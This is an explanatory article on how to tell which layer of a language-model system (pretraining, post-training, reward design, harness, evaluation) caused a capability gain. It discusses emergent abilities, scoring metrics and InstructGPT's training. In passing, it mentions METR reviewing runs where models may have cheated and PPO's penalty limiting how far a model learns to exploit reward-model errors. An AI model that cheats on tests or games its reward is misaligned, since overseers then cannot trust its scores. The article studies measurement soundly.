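# How to tell whether pretraining, post-training, reward design, evaluation or harness code made a language model better

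## The layers of a language model system and what it means to credit one of them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine a network of this kind with other software, and an improvement in such a product may come from almost any part of it. The developer may have trained a stronger network on more or better text, or changed either the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or the rule that scores answers during that training. Someone may also have written better software around the network. Sometimes the system only appears to have improved because the test changed.

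Attribution means finding out which of these happened. This matters in practice because the parts differ in who controls them and how long they take to change. Anyone can copy surrounding software within days, while a stronger underlying network takes months of computing that few organisations can afford. A forecaster who mistakes one for the other is likely to mispredict the next year's progress.

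### One request, from typing to score

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a date parser that fails on leap years. A program called the harness, or scaffold, receives the request and adds standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and perhaps some of the project's files. A tokenizer then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, some of which only mark the structure of a conversation.

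The next layer is the serving software, which runs the network on a data centre's chips. It passes the tokens through the network's weights, the numbers that training has set, and gets back a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same weights should give the same probabilities on any machine, and mostly they do. But *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, reports that the company found faults in some set-ups when it scored other developers' open models in two common serving programs on two generations of chip.

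Pretraining taught the network to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result, called the base model, is good at continuing documents. Given a bug report, it may well continue with a second user's complaint about the same bug, since such complaints tend to follow bug reports on the web. Post-training then adjusted the weights to make a useful continuation likely, in this case a request to run the project's tests, written in the exact format that the harness can parse. The harness runs the tests, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on tokens or time.

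If the request belongs to a benchmark, a scoring program now runs hidden tests on the repaired code and records a pass or a fail. The benchmark score is the average result over many such tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. This is a fair first summary of the layers, but it omits evaluation.

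### Who can change each layer, and how fast

A layer, in what follows, is a part of the system that can change its results. There are five.

Only the developer controls **pretraining**, and it is slow. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. Many developers now add a late stage of next-token training, called mid-training, on selected data such as mathematics, code or worked solutions. Writers disagree about whether mid-training counts as pretraining or post-training.

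**Post-training** covers all training after the base model. It is mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts paired with desired responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers or actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. The developer controls this layer too, unless it has published the weights, in which case anyone with enough computing power can post-train the model. Post-training also moves faster than pretraining. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams arrive with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year on aerodynamics and improve the car more within the season than from one chassis to the next. The newsletter gives the example of OLMoE, an open model whose second version raised the team's average on its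 post-training tests from 35 to 48 "without touching the majority of pretraining". Interconnects counts mid-training as post-training, so someone who counts it as part of pretraining could credit some of those 13 points to the base model, even while agreeing about what the team did.

**Reward design** is the choice of what answers are scored on in RL, such as human preference, a correct final result, a passed test or a tidy format. It is part of the post-training recipe, but it is listed separately here because two runs can share a base model, an algorithm and a set of prompts and still use different rewards. Changing the reward may take only a few lines of code, but finding out what the change did takes another training run.

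**The harness** is the code that supplies tools, context, retries and stopping rules without changing the model's weights. Anyone who can call the model through an API can work on this layer, and a competent engineer can change it in an afternoon.

**Evaluation** means the tasks, prompts, scoring rule, budgets and machines used to turn a system's behaviour into a number. Whoever runs the test controls these. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Staff try the new model on a small development set, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs per task on a larger set, check whether the token budget was big enough, and review runs in which the model may have cheated, rescoring some of them. The scoring rule alone can change a result a great deal. METR's *Notes*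 record that maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

This list omits serving software because, ideally, it makes no difference to the output. A careful comparison therefore holds the serving software fixed, and an odd result is a reason to check whether it is the cause.

### Why gains arrive as jumps

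Steady progress can look sudden because models are released at intervals. If a developer's internal models gain one point a month and it releases a model twice a year, the public sees no change for six months and then a six-point jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that a higher cadence of releases also "mechanically looks like faster progress", so the research organisation repeated its analysis with values interpolated between releases.

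Developers also release changes to several layers at once. That report found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up from about the time in 2024 when reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to write out long chains of working before they answer, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. But over the same few months, developers put more RL into post-training, used more computing power on each answer and had their models produce reasoning tokens, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of these three changes.

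A small gain can also carry a system across a threshold of usefulness. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better in late 2025 but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that made much harder coding problems solvable. One economic reason to expect such thresholds is that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot (METR, 2026). A rise from 96% to 98.5% hardly shows on a chart, but it may determine whether such a task is automated.

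Finally, any one test distinguishes models well only over a limited range of ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists one small model at 8% and another at 19%, although they are only about three points apart on its general capability scale (138.8 and 142.0). Models far below that range all score near zero, and models far above it will all score near 100%. As ability rises steadily, scores therefore barely change at first, then rise steeply, then level off.

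### Credit as a counterfactual comparison

Crediting a layer with a gain means claiming that the system would have performed worse without the change to that layer. The test is to change only that layer and measure the difference in performance. This can be hard because the comparison needs a system that nobody had a reason to build, such as last year's base model with this year's post-training. Developers can build such a system, but outsiders usually can't. Outsiders can still test different combinations of finished models and harnesses, as users of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4 do.

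Even with every system on the table, credit can be ambiguous. Take an invented benchmark and four systems:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Old base model** | 40 | 50 |
| **New base model** | 45 | 70 |

The total gain is 30 points. Changing the base model first adds 5 points (40 to 45), and the new post-training then adds 25 (45 to 70). Changing the post-training first adds 10 points (40 to 50), and the new base model then adds 20 (50 to 70). The credit due to pretraining is therefore 5 or 20 points, and the credit due to post-training is 25 or 10, depending on which changed first. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and a laboratory could have made the changes in either order.

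The trouble comes from the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both layers change:

70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15

The two changes add 5 and 10 separately but 30 together, which is 15 more than their sum. We would expect this kind of interaction if RL can only strengthen good answers that the model already sometimes produces, because a better base model produces them more often. Interconnects cites the common view among researchers that "stronger base models are better starting points for RL".

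Credit can also be hard to divide within pretraining. In its newsletter, Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. At a training scale of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, meaning it got the same result with about a sixth of the computing. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it was 26 times as efficient. The credit the design deserves therefore depends on how much computing power is used, and when design and computing power both improve over the same period, there is no natural way to split the gain between them.

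A standard way to get a single answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. It averages each layer's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could have come:

- Pretraining: (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5
- Post-training: (25 + 10) / 2 = 17.5

The shares add up to 30, and neither layer gets extra credit for being added last. With two layers, the method gives each layer the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction, so the shares are 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 and 10 + 7.5 = 17.5.

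Averaging makes the shares add up to the total gain, but no swap in the table changes the score by pretraining's share of 12.5 points. A developer that took the new base model out of the finished system would lose 20 points, and a rival that put it under the old post-training would gain 5. Anyone making a decision needs one of those two numbers. The shares also depend on how finely the system is divided. Suppose the new post-training consisted of two changes, better examples and a better reward, and the 15 extra points appear only when both are combined with the new base model. Averaging then divides the 15 points three ways instead of two, so pretraining's share drops from 12.5 to 10 although no score has changed.

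The number of measurements also grows quickly. Five layers, each in an old and a new version, make 32 possible systems and 120 orders in which to replace the layers. "The same post-training" on another base model is also hard to define, since engineers tune a recipe to the model they are training. Carrying the recipe over unchanged may put the old model at a disadvantage, while retuning it changes two things at once. For most purposes, publishing the four scores is more informative than publishing the two shares.

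### Three yardsticks

**Pretraining loss** measures a base model by its average surprise at unseen text. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The average over all tokens is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its base models. It is useful for attribution because it isolates one layer. Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not lower it, according to OpenAI's announcement as reported in overfeed.news'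 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names two drawbacks: the measure misses everything after pretraining, and its value changes with the tokenizer and data set. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces raises the average loss per piece, so raw figures from two model families are not comparable.

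**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the overlaps let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The method assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge "is of course not the case". Many of the scores also come from outside sources that ran different models in different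 harnesses, so C includes some harness effects that are then attributed to the model.

Because the curve is S-shaped, an apparent interaction between two changes can be an artefact of the scale. If two changes each triple a system's odds of solving a task, a system that starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) reaches 25% (1 to 3) with either change alone and 50% (1 to 1) with both. That is an interaction of 10 percentage points, but there is no interaction on the ability scale, where tripling the odds is always the same step. In the invented example, with scores of 40, 45, 50 and 70, about half of the gain is interaction on either scale. Anyone who reports that two layers reinforced each other ought to state the units used.

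**The time horizon** expresses ability as the length of a task, in human working time. METR times skilled people on a suite of mostly software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each system. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the steepness of the decline, and h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). A horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would take, and the system usually finishes such tasks much faster. A horizon always describes a model together with its harness.

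Long time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A better record can also lower the estimated horizon. When METR refitted the data for that model with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few silly failures. Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The task suite changes as well. METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and by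 November had added tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Using two measures together can partly substitute for an experiment. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the ECI from that loss and the release date. With base-model loss held fixed, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. Roughly half of the progress therefore came without an improvement in pretraining, as measured by base-model loss.

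*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. On Ivanov's figures, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But those figures rest on a correlation across models that different companies built, and Ivanov doubts how well it carries over to closed models. The formula also adds the effects of loss and date, so it can't capture an interaction between them. If better base models make post-training more productive, a cap would also slow the half of progress that comes from post-training.

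### Which layer, and whose research

Which layer produced a gain is a separate question from who or what did the research behind it, though people often confuse the two. Either human engineers or AI agents running experiments may produce a pretraining improvement or a better harness. To credit a layer, one compares two systems that differ in one part, but crediting AI with the research requires comparing the laboratory with an imagined version that has no AI assistants, a comparison nobody can run.

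The estimates are correspondingly loose. In November 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

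OpenAI's recent pretraining gains show that which layer improved and who or what improved it are separate questions. The commenter gw accepts that the base models improved sharply in 2026 and offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the default hypothesis. Someone who thinks AI agents did much of the work can still agree with gw that pretraining improved, and by how much. To determine how much the agents contributed, they would need the laboratory's records of who ran which experiments and an estimate of how long the same experiments would have taken without AI.

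## Emergent abilities: jumps that depended on how answers were scored

In the early 2020s, developers trained families of models that differed mainly in scale. On some tests, the smaller models did no better than guessing while the largest did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, and argued that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Much of the research since then has been about whether the jumps came from pretraining at larger scale suddenly producing new abilities, as the results suggested, or from the way the models were evaluated.

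Arithmetic is one example. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, includes problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on these until they reached 13 billion parameters (the network's weights) and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original GPT-3 paper, reports that the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right.

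Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. In three model families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. In both examples, the prompt included a few solved problems, and the models had no further training for the task.

Size alone did not explain even these results. LaMDA needed about five times as much computing as GPT-3 before its arithmetic scores rose sharply. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested PaLM's training data and network design as possible reasons, but testing every difference separately would have cost too much. Such guesses can be wrong. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design or training objective might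 explain its failure on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, but PaLM later beat chance on that test at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

### How exact scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could create the jumps. Their explanation starts from the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that a model has N parameters, that c and α are constants (with α negative), and that an answer counts only if all K of its tokens are right. Then:

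loss per token = (N/c)^α

p(one token right) = exp(−loss per token)

p(whole answer right) ≈ p(one token right)^K

For an answer of ten tokens, the last line gives:

| Each token right | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the number of errors halves but the score more than triples. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model gets all ten tokens right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability entirely. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula still produces curves much like the published ones.

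Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. It can double the right option's probability from 0.15 to 0.30 and still score zero if it gives a wrong option 0.40.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answer was improving while their scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

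Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, scores improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even exact-match accuracy was above chance for every model. Both metrics scored the same outputs, so evaluation alone accounts for the different shapes of the curves.

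"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a hand-labelled list for BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage depends on how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics, since metrics used on most tasks would account for most of the jumps even if they didn't cause them. The paper's rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence that the jumps depended on the metric. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

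Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In a family of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, larger networks made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every reported jump. The researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

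Progress can also look abrupt when neighbouring models on a chart are far apart. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues filled these gaps in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from Meta's OPT models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the finished models showed a sudden breakthrough, performance improved smoothly during training. Average accuracy on 74 BIG-Bench tasks followed perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and models of different sizes were about equally accurate at the same perplexity.

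### What the metric argument leaves standing

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A payment to an account number with nine of its ten digits right will not arrive, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For such tasks exact matching is the right measure, and a rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a large change in what a user can do with the model. The metric argument shows only that such a rise doesn't prove an equally sudden change inside the model.

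It also suggests that researchers could forecast jumps by measuring the smooth quantity, extending its trend and calculating the score from it. In practice this has been hard. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for pretraining loss with much less conclusive work on how particular abilities scale.

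Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) posed a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same training corpus, tokenizer and network design. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more training text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell, but on the other four they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

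Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability by a loss threshold, which they write as η. A loss threshold implies a size threshold when the amount of training text is fixed. If loss falls with size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, the ability appears once

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. This would explain why the size at which an ability appears differs between model families, and it is a reason to attribute the gain to pretraining as a whole rather than to the number of parameters.

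The threshold also appeared under a different metric. On the two exams, the probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues showed that this need not mean a model has got better at identifying the right answer. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither identifies the right option better than chance. The early improvement only brought the models towards 0.75. A smooth Brier curve, like the ones Schaeffer and colleagues drew for LaMDA, may therefore partly reflect a model becoming less confident in its guesses.

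Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams, so exact matching may still explain the threshold on the mathematics problems. The figure of 2.2 depends on their text and tokenizer, and would differ for other models. A threshold on a multiple-choice exam could also have a simpler cause than a new ability. To do well, a model must connect each option's letter with its content, and it may fail to do this even if it knows a lot about history or law.

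### Training on the test task

Test format affects when an ability becomes visible. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), early checkpoints of the open model OLMo 7B did better at analogies when choosing between answers than when producing one. If format matters this much, a model whose training text happened to contain many exam questions would have an advantage over one that knew just as much but had seen few.

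Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured this advantage in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about the kind of task in a test when training a model, such as by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing a text mixture because it raises benchmark scores. They do not consider this cheating. It also differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions or answers appear in the training data. Contamination later complicated results on Qwen models.

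They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare the groups at equal computing, they fitted

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − e) + θ × new

where C is pretraining compute, e is the point at which scores leave chance, and "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' advantage. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

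Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

Fine-tuning might equalise any two groups of models for reasons unrelated to their training history, so the researchers also created the advantage artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The gap resembled the one between old and new models and vanished once both groups received the further fine-tuning.

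Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the newer models' lead depended on the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally compare the probabilities a model gives each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, a large lead appeared. When they put MMLU into the continuation format, the lead on MMLU disappeared. Practice at multiple-choice questions could explain this pattern more easily than memorised MMLU answers could.

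The correction also lowered the emergence point. Among the older models, MMLU scores originally rose above chance at about 10^22 operations, the scale of the model Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10^20, the scale of Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after. Switching to the Brier score, by contrast, left a sharp rise between 10^22 and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, then, equal preparation largely removes the jump, while changing the metric alone does not. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Snell and colleagues have used the same effect for forecasting, by fine-tuning smaller models and tracking how the emergence point shifts.

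How much of the newer models' lead was real depends on the task. Learning to answer with a letter doesn't teach a model any law, but training on 600,000 mathematics examples does teach it some mathematics, which makes the base model more useful to someone with a mathematics problem. The 19-point lead on GSM8K may therefore have been a real gain, though it came from task-relevant data that anyone could easily have given the older models later. Developers had moved this data, which is typical of post-training, into pretraining.

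After the correction, the best scores at each level of training compute had still improved since November 2023, by about a sixth as much as the uncorrected scores suggested. Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out differences in what they cost to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of training compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

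### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most charts of emergence show one training run at each model size. But two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently, because a random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. This variation adds to any noise from the machines that run the test.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did poorly. As networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one network per size could see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on the seeds.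 The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

Repeating a full pretraining run 80 times would cost too much for larger models, so they instead replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with random weights and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they did not produce a valid choice, while others scored 25% or more. With the same mixture, all copies of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better. The difference in scores therefore depended mostly on whether a copy had learned the answer format, which fits the finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that format accounts for much of the jump on MMLU.

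Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the network for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did, and the point in training at which models learned it varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because that probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

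The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the new patterns caused it. But the evidence comes from small models and mainly from single prompts. It also concerns sudden learning during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

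A model can learn single skills abruptly while its benchmark average improves smoothly, because the average draws on many skills and sudden gains at different times tend to even out. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that different grammar rules improved at different checkpoints while training loss fell smoothly. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares fifty pretraining runs, found performance on ordinary benchmarks largely stable across seeds. Chance seems to affect when a model learns each skill more than the order in which it learns them. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the order in which tasks passed 50% accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.86 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order.

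The chapter on emergent abilities in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents their suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claiming that an ability is emergent: the jump should persist under a continuous score, within groups of equally difficult questions and under different prompts, and researchers should look for an internal change that precedes it. The MMLU jump does poorly on the prompt check because scores rise much more smoothly with another question format. The evidence for the sequence-repetition skill in small Pythia models includes a continuous score and an identified mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that the broad abilities on the 2022 list arise in the same way.

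## InstructGPT: instruction following from a small amount of further training

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, but Fortune (2022) reported that getting the model to write what a user wanted could be very difficult. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on a small amount of human feedback to produce a new family of models, InstructGPT, which it made the default for its customers in January 2022. Because GPT-3 itself stayed the same, the case comes close to the ideal comparison of one base model with and without new post-training.

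OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compares GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's response began "People went to the moon".

### Why more text did not teach this

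GPT-3's response was a reasonable prediction, because on the web a request like this one often appears in a list of similar requests, such as a worksheet or a page of writing prompts.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that another request follows 60% of such prompts, background material follows 30% and an answer follows 10%. If the model gives these outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected pretraining loss is

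−(0.6 ln p₁ + 0.3 ln p₂ + 0.1 ln p₃)

The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that answered 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% equally between the other two options would be much more useful, but its loss would be about 4.8. Training on more text of the same kind moves a model towards the first set of probabilities. Its answers may get better, but it will still answer only about one prompt in ten.

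*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically respond to a question by repeating it, adding further questions, supplying more context, or answering in a way that people don't find helpful. A model that does this may still be able to answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what a list did in a short program, the response they published was a set of multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. Post-training can raise that share without teaching the model anything about code.

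### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, most of which they had also written themselves; the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these responses. The loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people preferred the output of models trained for longer, so the researchers made 16 passes. Even here, better text prediction and better responses were different things.

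2. **Ranked comparisons and a reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers then trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give each response a score r, using the loss

   −ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

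The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance.

3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produced responses to about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards responses with high values of

   r(response) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the current model gives the response, and p_old is the same probability for the model from step 1. The second term penalises drift from that model, which limits how much the current model can learn to score well through mistakes in the reward model. In the version called InstructGPT, the researchers also mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text.

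For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the demonstration step used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day) and the RL step used 60. GPT-3's pretraining used 3,640, so the two steps used about 0.13% and 1.6% as much. These figures exclude the contractors' labour, which was probably harder to reproduce than the computing.

### What the raters' preference shows

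Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison held the network design, the prompts and the raters fixed, but it changed both the size of the base model and the post-training. To these raters, post-training mattered more than a hundredfold increase in size. Comparing models of equal size is a cleaner test of post-training, and raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

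Some of that advantage was available without training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix to the user's request that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without a prefix and 71% against GPT-3 with the better of the prefixes they found. On the reward model's log-odds scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so an hour or two of prompt writing closed about half of the gap.

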